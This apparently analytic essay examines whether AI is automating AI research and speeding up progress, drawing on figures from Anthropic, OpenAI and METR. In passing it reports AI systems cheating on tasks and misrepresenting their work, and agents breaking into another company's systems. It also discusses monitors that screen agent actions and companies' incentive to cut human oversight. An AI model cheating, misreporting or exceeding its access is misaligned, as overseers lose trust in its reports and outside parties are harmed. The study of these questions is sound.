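Narayanan also argues that better AI makes people more capable, so we should compare AI working alone with people using AI. He thinks people using AI can do better. But that is true only while the people add something, and the objection is that they may stop doing so.

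### Progress or oversight

Some of the new work might be needed for human control or understanding but not for progress. Narayanan argues that human understanding is central to why we do science, and he expects new jobs for people who extract that understanding from AI's solutions. He calls automated peer review a trap because it would give AI control over the direction of research. Both are reasons to keep people involved, but a company could ignore them and still build a more capable model.

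Other evaluation does affect progress. If a company chooses the wrong tests, its models will get better at passing them without becoming more useful, and it will waste compute on the wrong experiments. We can tell which kind of work a task is by asking whether the next model would be worse if nobody did it.

In the earlier example, the 60 new tasks for people lowered the limit on research output from 100 times to about five times. If all 60 were oversight tasks and the company dropped them, the limit would return to 100 times. Dropping ten such tasks before automation, when people did everything, would have saved relatively little. So the more of the research AI does, the more a company could gain by cutting human oversight.

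Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to prevent this, because poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be worth using. They also want regulation to help keep people in control, and they describe their view as much as a prescription as a prediction. Second Thoughts similarly reduces the view to a prediction that there is no fast path to AI general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of earlier technologies, and a choice to keep people in the loop even when removing them is tempting.

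Toner and colleagues expect competition to push companies to automate as fast as they can, even if they dislike losing human oversight. The market argument seems weaker for internal research than for products. A customer who gets bad results can leave, but a failed experiment only wastes some compute, and a successful one that nobody understands doesn't hurt the company at first. Companies that dropped their reviewers could move faster than those that kept them, so this part of the human work would probably last only under rules that applied to all companies.

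## How much of AI research is automated, and which tasks resist

In the explosion scenario, the research tasks that people still do are the ones AI will learn next. In the Amdahl's law and expanding pie scenarios, people remain central because at least some of those tasks are different in kind, or because new ones keep appearing. During 2026, AI companies published enough about their own work for outsiders to start checking which description fits better. Most of their figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster research has become.

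### AI's share of the code

*When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, reports that the company's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In September 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions, according to the company's filing for its planned stock-market listing, cited in Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

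The May figure counts lines of production code that Anthropic's records credit to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because the records have gaps and because some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools rather than people. The company's leaders had already put the share at 90% or more, but their figure included scripts and experimental code. Some of the apparent rise between May and September could therefore come from a change in what the company counted.

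Other companies have been vaguer. Chan and colleagues quote Google as saying that almost all of its work on code, technical design and research ideas uses AI, though how much depends on the task. Google's statement would be true even if many of its researchers only asked a chatbot an occasional question.

A high share also doesn't prove that people write less code than before. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of it, the other 20% was still 1.6 times an engineer's entire output in 2024. People probably do type less, since some of that 20% came from automatic tools, and one employee said they hadn't written any code for about five months. But much of Claude's share is code that nobody would otherwise have written. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one class of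 errors, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

Claude now also reviews every proposed change to Anthropic's code. The company estimates that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Many of its staff, though not all, think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good.

### From helping to leading

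In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype index that covers its AI research as a whole. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement).

| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | Less than at AL3 | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction | 64–74% |
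| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level request, while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5, fully autonomous | Everything from finding a problem to deploying the solution | None |

In February, Claude led less than 1% of the work. The rise since then is very steep, but the boundary between AL3 and AL4 may exaggerate it. If Claude needed a little less direction each month on a thousand similar tasks, the index would stay flat for several months, then jump when all the tasks moved up a level at about the same time.

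Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from Slack messages and other internal documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company warns about using AI to evaluate AI's work and about the lack of a standard method. The records may also be a biased sample, because they include the long written trail an agent leaves when it fixes a bug but not the bad idea a researcher drops on the walk to work.

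In September OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system.

OpenAI's coding agents need a lot of supervision. The company used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded at tasks from researchers, and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Among the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one human intervention. An intervention could be a brief correction or a completely new plan, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the work people did.

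OpenAI also sorted the text its agents produced by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. This is weaker evidence of human control than it seems, because planning would make up a small share of the text even if agents did all the planning. "Stop this run and try half the learning rate" is an important decision that takes only nine words, while the code to carry it out may be hundreds of lines long.

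OpenAI's definition of the intern also leaves our main question open because it covers only well-defined tasks. It excludes turning a vague problem into such a task, which is where many researchers expect AI to have the most trouble.

### Which tasks agents finish alone

The most detailed figures come from a second OpenAI report in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Between March and October 2026, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents still failed most of these tasks without help.

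The averages don't show the large differences between kinds of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives figures for three broad categories, in addition to those in OpenAI's own summary.

| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
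| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code to run models and serve them to users | 25% |

In the previous section, Narayanan argued that AI is much better at tasks where the result is easy to check. These figures don't fit that pattern neatly. Agents failed three times out of four at writing code that serves a model, even though it is fairly easy to test whether such code returns the right output quickly. They did much better at communication, where success is partly a matter of taste.

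One explanation is that the tasks differ in difficulty as well as in how easy they are to check. Serving software is large and intricate, and a small mistake can break it. Another explanation is that a judge can easily see when code is broken but may accept a mediocre summary as a success. If so, the high success rates for work that is hard to check are also the least reliable.

Ease of checking also determines how much work a failed attempt creates for people. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 46% of the time and each attempt is independent. If a computer can check the result automatically, the agent can try again, and its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts is 1 − 0.54³, or about 84%. If only an expert can tell a good result from a bad one, the expert may have to examine all three. An agent with the same success rate can therefore nearly automate one kind of work but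 help only modestly with another. Real attempts aren't fully independent, since an agent that misunderstands a task will often misunderstand it again.

OpenAI warned that part of the improvement in agents' success rate may come from changes in which tasks researchers give them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). The rate will rise without any improvement in AI if researchers learn to avoid tasks that agents fail at, but it will understate how much AI has improved if they start giving agents harder tasks.

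### Research with a score to beat

Controlled tests avoid this problem because the task stays the same. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

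Anthropic cautions that the size of these speed-ups depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and that real training runs won't become 52 times as fast. The comparison between models is more informative. In less than a year, AI went from slightly worse than a skilled person to far better at this task, which has a fixed goal and a result that a computer can measure within minutes.

Anthropic also gave its agents a more open-ended AI safety project, studying whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed all the experiments and shared their findings with one another. Anthropic scored the results between a floor, the weak supervisor's own performance, and a ceiling, the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, a method that scored 70 would recover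 half of the gap.

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, and the agents recovered 97%. The agents worked 800 hours in total, about ten times what two people work in an ordinary week, but the computing cost only about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to the much larger models that Anthropic uses in its products.

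That last point matters a lot for research, because a method is usually valuable only if it works outside the experiment that produced it. Agents with a score to optimise and enough attempts can find methods that work on the test and little else. Human researchers do this too, but they make fewer attempts. So the experiment is good evidence that AI can search for solutions without guidance once someone has defined success, but much weaker evidence that AI can judge whether the definition was good.

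A research paper has no numerical score of this kind. Chan and colleagues mention an automated system that came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. AI can therefore produce work that reviewers accept as research, but workshops usually have lower standards than the conferences that host them, and a paper can pass review without being useful.

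AI also still fails at some problems with a clear answer. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 can't solve some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. They add that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, which makes it risky to trust an agent's report that it has succeeded.

### Judging what to try next

Judgement is harder to test because nobody knows what would have happened if a researcher had chosen differently. Anthropic tested it using real sessions in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, gave various models the work up to that point, and had them propose the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether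 the model's step or the researcher's was better.

The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time.

The result is less impressive than it sounds, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had made a poor decision. When it repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Given this 20% and Mythos Preview's 64% on the poor decisions, the model would win more than half of all decisions only if researchers chose poorly about two-thirds of the time, which seems unlikely.

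Anthropic acknowledges that this test isn't a fair comparison between people and models, and uses it to compare models with one another. The 13-point gain in about five months is an early sign that models are getting better at some kinds of judgement. A model could also be useful as a second opinion even if it isn't better overall, as long as the researcher can recognise a good suggestion.

But "judgement" covers both small and large decisions. Researchers can usually tell within hours whether a debugging step was a good one, so a company can collect thousands of examples and train AI on them. A decision to spend a year on a new kind of model produces one result, long afterwards, and many other factors could explain its success or failure. AI's progress on small decisions is some evidence about how it will do on large ones, but companies will have much less data to train it on those.

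### Where the ideas come from

For its November report, OpenAI asked researchers to identify who had come up with the central ideas behind two of its models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pretraining researchers credited all of these ideas to people and said AI had helped implement them.

Their answers changed for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. The pretraining researchers said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. For both models, researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named.

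These are the recollections of a small group, and it's hard to divide the credit for an idea that emerged in conversation. Researchers may overrate their own contributions, or their product's if they work for an AI company. Still, the difference between the two models is what we would expect if AI were moving from carrying out ideas to contributing them, starting in one part of the research.

OpenAI's staff disagree about how far automation will go. Infobae reports that some think agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop", low-quality output that a person must review closely before using it at a larger scale. One researcher thought people still had better ideas but had no confidence that this would last much longer.

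Anthropic argues that research taste may matter less than many people suppose. Major new ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart, and researchers make most of their progress in between by scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is already good at much of this work. Even if it never acquires good taste, people could spend most of their time choosing directions, and each person could oversee far more work than before. Anthropic also suspects that AI will eventually learn taste, as it learned to explain why a joke is funny.

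The first part of this argument is a convincing reason to expect rapid progress, but it's consistent with every scenario except perhaps the fizzle. An explosion requires people's share of the work to keep shrinking, which will happen only if the second part is also right. The jokes are little evidence either way, because people can tell within seconds whether an explanation of a joke makes sense, while experts may disagree for years about whether a research direction was worth pursuing. Anthropic also says that its staff now have far more ideas, tools and projects than they can pursue. Choosing well among ideas becomes more important as they become plentiful.

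In the 2025 interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers agreed more about the early stages than about the end point. Seventeen of the 25 expected AI to become good at programming first, then to work more independently, and eventually to make scientific discoveries. From these interviews, Field and colleagues distinguished three stages:

1. AI speeds up researchers' work, but human oversight limits the pace.
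2. AI handles parts of the research by itself while people keep control of the overall direction.
3. AI carries out complete research cycles.

By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were mostly in the second stage, as the interviewees had expected. The interviewees disagreed about the step to the third. One researcher at a frontier company thought that a model that was really good at coding would already be almost very good at machine-learning research, and might need only "a little bit of actual work" to get there. Evidence since then partly supports this view. Coding ability has let AI do much of the work of running experiments and analysing results, but OpenAI's agents still fail at most four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, and people still choose the research directions.

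A professor in the same study expected people to become the bottleneck in the third stage and companies to try to remove them "by all means". Companies could try this before AI's judgement matches that of the best researchers, because they might accept somewhat worse decisions if they came a hundred times as fast.

### The work that grows up around agents

People have already become a bottleneck for some of the work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, the agents employees direct interactively were working six hours for every hour of human work. Even employees outside technical roles would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

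Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents in the same study spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to answer a question, approve a step or give the next instruction. "Meta-work" (setting up, directing and supervising AI systems) rose from 10% of the study's interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement, and less on technical knowledge.

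The waiting time is what we'd expect under Amdahl's law, since faster agents would only wait longer. The meta-work looks more like the expanding pie, because hardly any of it existed before companies had agents to supervise. Both findings cover all of Anthropic, including its lawyers and sales staff, so they may not describe its researchers well.

Human work on safety has also grown. At OpenAI, the documented time that researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, more in absolute terms than in any other major research area. The increase came partly from new hires and partly from researchers who moved from other work. Growth sped up after July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. So automation created work for people here, though much of it may be oversight that a less careful company could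 skip and still build a better model.

AI is also taking over parts of this new work. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and an automated monitor checked every action before it took effect. A second system examined the agents' activity afterwards and, according to Mint, flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. It passed about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to people.

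## Whether automation has sped up AI progress so far

Anthropic and OpenAI have handed a large part of their research work to agents, but a company can automate a lot of work without getting better models any sooner. Automation speeds up progress only if faster tasks make developers faster overall, the extra code leads to something useful, and that useful work brings forward the next improvement in the models. Some of the gain can be lost at each step.

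### From faster tasks to finished software

The best-known experiment found no speedup even in individual programming tasks. In 2025, METR asked 16 experienced programmers to bring real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for years. METR randomly chose which of the 246 tasks they could use AI for. According to eWeek's *Surprise*, tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it.

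The programmers didn't notice the slowdown. Davison reports in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that they had expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. Most of them used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than the models of late 2026, so the slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. The gap between belief and measurement still matters because much of the later evidence is people's estimates of their own speed.

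METR tried to repeat the measurement with newer tools. In February 2026 it thought AI was probably speeding programmers up more than it had a year earlier. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR's statement that, because of selection effects, its data was "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. Such effects would arise if, for example, the people who gain most from AI refused to join a study that made them do half their work without it.

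Survey estimates are larger. Cunningham and colleagues cite a May 2026 METR survey in which technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive. They also cite Anthropic's description of Claude Mythos Preview, in which staff reported a roughly fourfold gain, but they think that figure is very likely too high.

Records of what programmers produce don't depend on anyone's memory. He et al. (2026) found pull requests, the bundles of changes that programmers submit to a project, at 2.09 times their baseline. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the work through to release and found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%.

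AI research might lose less of the gain from automated coding than software companies do. Researchers can often discard an experiment's code after it has worked once, whereas a company that sells software has to test it, maintain it and find customers for it. But running the experiment still takes time and compute, which can limit the gain for research.

The size of a speed-up also depends on how many easy improvements are left. Mythos Preview made Anthropic's test code for training a small model about 52 times as fast, but that code started out inefficient. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a harder version of the problem that METR set agents, based on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, the volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps.

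METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run on improving a record from March 2026. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, improved it by about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimated that people now need about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, for each further 1%, so $10,000 of human work would have improved it by about 4%. The best agents were cheaper than people only on small budgets, up to about $3,300.

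METR stresses that the human cost is very uncertain, and companies have since released stronger models. Still, the speedrun is closer to real research at a frontier company, where skilled people have already found many of the easy savings.

### Faster trends and their causes

We can check directly whether models are improving faster. One measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of 37 tests into a single score. In Epoch's data, the best score has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year since 2024, almost twice as fast as before.

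METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Clark puts it at about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours in early 2026. In January 2026 METR calculated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the longer record. METR later lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, and Anthropic now puts the doubling time at roughly four months.

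AI progress seems to have accelerated. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data that wasn't used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models.

But automation probably did not cause that first acceleration, because the trends steepened in 2024, when AI wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code. People developed the reasoning models, with rapidly growing resources. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 and that staff at frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. Growth in these inputs would produce fast progress even if AI did none of the research.

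If automation had started to speed up AI progress, we would expect a second acceleration after coding agents became useful in 2025. Epoch's index doesn't clearly show one among released models. The top score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, roughly the same rate as since 2024.

Individual models can give a misleading impression of the pace of progress. Anthropic placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the trend of its earlier models on its own version of the index. At the old rate of 13.6 points a year, that is about five months of extra progress. Opus 4.7, which came out later, was only about one point above the trend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd concludes that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

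Time horizons are no longer much help, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Mythos Preview had already reached that limit in the spring of 2026. Clark reports that Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, thought it was reasonable to expect a horizon of about 100 hours by the end of the year. That would take only three more doublings from 12 hours, but METR couldn't confirm it with its current tasks.

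Test scores can also rise because companies train their models for the tests. Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects that popular benchmarks serve as training goals, since companies pay for new training data that closely resembles the questions. If a company used AI to produce such data faster, its scores would rise faster, though its models might not improve as quickly at anything else.

### Anthropic's twofold test

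In the July 2026 version of its safety policy, Anthropic committed itself to a definition of when AI is dramatically speeding up its progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the definition's two conditions. First, overall capabilities must be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, or Anthropic must expect them to. Second, the acceleration must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

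The result matters in practice because, according to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic plans that by the time it reaches this point, it will have made its models harder to steal and will be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusions about automated research, and that the staff survey behind them was weak evidence. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold.

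*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version of the August report was less definite. Its central estimate was that progress was just under twice as fast. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from one of the indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI had advanced "drastically faster" since the summer.

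Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR then studied the question inside the company. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for more than eleven weeks. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, compute, staffing and AI use. It took no payment from Anthropic.

They could also see models that the public couldn't. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, points out that someone looking only at released models could conclude that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. The unreleased models make that conclusion much harder to defend.

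METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Its main estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

| Measurement or judgement | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times |
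| Scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Scores with every developer's models included | 1.4 times |

The last row is the hardest to reconcile with the twofold estimate. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR. One is that the earlier scores understated how good Anthropic's models were, which would make the later rise look too steep. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

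METR also warns that the index could exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If so, Anthropic could be improving twice as fast as in those years and still not meet its own test, which compares the current rate with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much.

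METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious alternative explanation, didn't cause the speedup. In 2025 Lambert argued that progress was too closely tied to rising compute to suggest a feedback loop. METR's finding weakens that argument but doesn't refute it, because Anthropic's compute was still growing and nobody has observed how fast its models would improve if compute stayed fixed.

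METR also considered other causes. 80,000 Hours says that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted so long. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's share has since grown to perhaps 80%.

If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold then depends on how strictly we read the second condition. Cotra, who didn't work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who agreed with many of METR's conclusions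 but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect. In informal polls, those using the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, double the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR regards these polls as very weak evidence. Even if the answers were accurate, the whole programme might be only twice as fast. By Amdahl's formula, that would happen if AI did 55% of the work at 12 times the old speed and the other 45%, such as waiting for experiments, took as long as before.

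The public can't check most of the case. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other companies speed up. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The published scores support some acceleration at Anthropic fairly well. The claim that AI causes most of it rests largely on METR's judgement, which deserves some weight because METR had unusual access and had criticised Anthropic's earlier analysis.

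Anthropic's precautions will make the next measurement harder to interpret. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that the company has delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, and that it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make future models more capable. A slower rise in its models' scores in early 2027 won't necessarily mean that AI has become less useful for research.

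### Whether the gains can sustain themselves

Cunningham and colleagues split the feedback loop into three effects to find out whether better models are producing a self-sustaining acceleration or just a higher steady speed. Each effect is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%, and the acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three is more than 1.

| Effect | Value used | Basis |
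|---|---|---|
| Research effort on software efficiency | 1 | Both have roughly tripled each year |
| Software efficiency on model capability | 6.5 | How Epoch's index rises with training compute |
| Model capability on research effort | Unknown | Almost no direct evidence |

The first effect is the returns to research effort, r. For the second, Cunningham and colleagues assume that a given percentage increase in software efficiency helps a model as much as the same percentage increase in training compute. They define capability so that its natural logarithm rises by about 1 for each point on Epoch's index. The value of 6.5 therefore means that 1% more efficient software raises the index by about 0.065 points.

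The unknown third effect has to be larger than:

1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

So each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by at least 15%. If one point gives the company 15% more research effort, its software eventually becomes 15% more efficient, which raises the index by 0.15 × 6.5, or about one more point. Each improvement then leads to another of the same size. For example, Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, which scores one point higher, had made its research 15% more productive.

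Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual effect from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from the start of that period didn't clearly show that AI sped up engineering tasks. By the end, Anthropic's staff reported working about 4 times as fast. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). At that rate, each point of progress leads to about 0.6 of another through the feedback loop, so the effect fades unless the company adds people, compute or other inputs.

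This estimate is probably too high for the period it covers. It relies on staff's own judgments of their speed, and research effort rises by less than staff speed does because research also needs compute for experiments. The next table repeats the calculation with smaller gains in research effort over the same 16 points.

| Total gain over 16 points | Gain per point | How much stronger the effect would have to be |
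|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 9% | 1.7 times |
| 2 times | 4.4% | 3.4 times |
| 1.4 times | 2.1% | 7 times |

The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), he estimated that the loop would have to become 5 to 10 times stronger to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues' model gives the same range if AI has multiplied research effort by 1.3 to 1.6. That is at the low end of what technical workers reported in METR's survey, and the 2025 trial gives reason to discount such reports. Naam's estimate is therefore compatible with the model, although the threshold looks much closer if the gain is assumed to be fourfold.

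The assumed value of r matters as much. If software efficiency has been rising tenfold a year instead of tripling, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7% per point, which the 9% estimate would exceed. If it has been rising only 1.5-fold a year, the threshold rises to 42%. In their note for METR, two of the paper's writers call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

An average over 16 points could also hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to grow, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than that from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The polls at Anthropic also suggest a recent increase. If the staff's gain doubled between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model, and research effort rose in proportion, the effect would exceed 15% per point, provided the two models were less than five points apart. Those are two large assumptions, and the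 first relies on answers that METR considers very weak evidence.

Part of the recent speed-up may also depend on companies running much more AI. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable for research. But a share that grew 100-fold must have started at 1% or less, and it can't keep growing at that rate for long. If agents speed up research mainly because they get more compute each month, progress will stop accelerating when the company can't give them any more, unless the models also become more useful.

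METR found no evidence of a shortage of compute, data or algorithmic ideas that would stop further progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

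## Why each side can read the same data as support

By late 2026 AI companies had published far more about automated research than was available to participants in CSET's workshop, but both camps could find support in it. Toner and colleagues had expected this, concluding that it would be hard to settle the dispute in advance with evidence because both camps hold assumptions that let them treat a surprise as temporary.

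One of their examples is computer use. In 2025, frontier models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress can take this as a sign that the models lack general intelligence and that the bottleneck will last. Someone who expects fast progress can blame the software that connects a model to the screen, and predict that better software will quickly bring performance up to the model's real ability.

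In their other example, AI does a growing share of research tasks. Someone who expects fast progress sees momentum, because each task AI takes over speeds up automating the rest. Someone who expects slow progress may think companies are automating tasks that are unusually easy to define and check. If so, rapid progress on those tasks only brings companies sooner to the ones AI can't do.

All four readings are reasonable, but they depend on whether the software is holding the models back and whether the remaining tasks differ in kind, which we can't determine from the original observation. A low score on computer use looks the same whether the cause is bad software or a lack of intelligence. Toner and colleagues also point out that a ceiling nobody has hit may not exist or may have "not yet begun to bite".

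Both sides can also find support in newer evidence. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback from better AI to faster research was too weak to sustain an acceleration but was getting stronger. Sceptics can cite the feedback's current weakness, while believers can cite its upward trend.

### Two forecasts that fit every point so far

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI does its share of the research instantly and the rest takes as long as it always did. Some forecasters expect AI's share to reach 100%, and others expect it to stop at 95%. Early data provide little evidence about who is right, because both groups expect the share to rise to 95%.

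| AI's share of the work | Speed of research | Fits a rise to 100%? | Fits a stop at 95%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | Yes | Yes |
| 80% | 5 times | Yes | Yes |
| 90% | 10 times | Yes | Yes |
| 95%, for years | 20 times | No | Yes |
| 97% | 33 times | Yes | No |

An observation that fits both forecasts can still favour one of them slightly. Suppose we first think the forecasts are equally likely, and that the chance of seeing a 90% share by now was 0.8 under the forecast of 100% and 0.7 under the forecast of a stop at 95%. Seeing that share multiplies our odds by 0.8/0.7, which moves them from 50:50 to only about 53:47. To reach 95:5, we would need about 22 independent observations of the same strength, and successive readings of one rising trend aren't independent.

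Only a rise in AI's share above 95%, or a long halt there, would settle which side is right. By then, research is already at least twenty times as fast as it used to be. If AI's share stopped at 95% and we watched for six months to see whether it would move again, the company would meanwhile do as much research as it used to do in ten years.

Toner and colleagues have a similar worry about real data. Full automation requires AI to set research directions and lead whole projects, but there may be little evidence of progress on these tasks until shortly before full automation. They therefore think it may be hard to detect an intelligence explosion in advance, or to rule one out.

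The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because the sceptics in it chose a very high ceiling. If they expected AI's share to stop at 60%, the two forecasts would diverge when research was only 2.5 times as fast. People who expect AI progress to stay manageable need a fairly low ceiling, so their view should be easier to test than a forecast of a twentyfold speed-up followed by a halt. But they have to say where the ceiling is, and everyone has to agree on how to count AI's share, including whether the list of tasks covers new ones that automation creates.

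### What the two camps agree on

In the real dispute, the forecasts overlap for years. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, November 2025), written jointly by the two sides, describes how much they agree on. It grew out of the CSET workshop, where some of them had looked for a strong disagreement about the next few years and not found one.

The five writers agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best people can. Until then, they expect something else to become the bottleneck whenever AI takes over part of AI research, so overall progress will speed up but not dramatically. Both camps would therefore expect to see agents like those at Anthropic that spend most of their time waiting for a person, so a critic can't use them as evidence against *AI 2027*.

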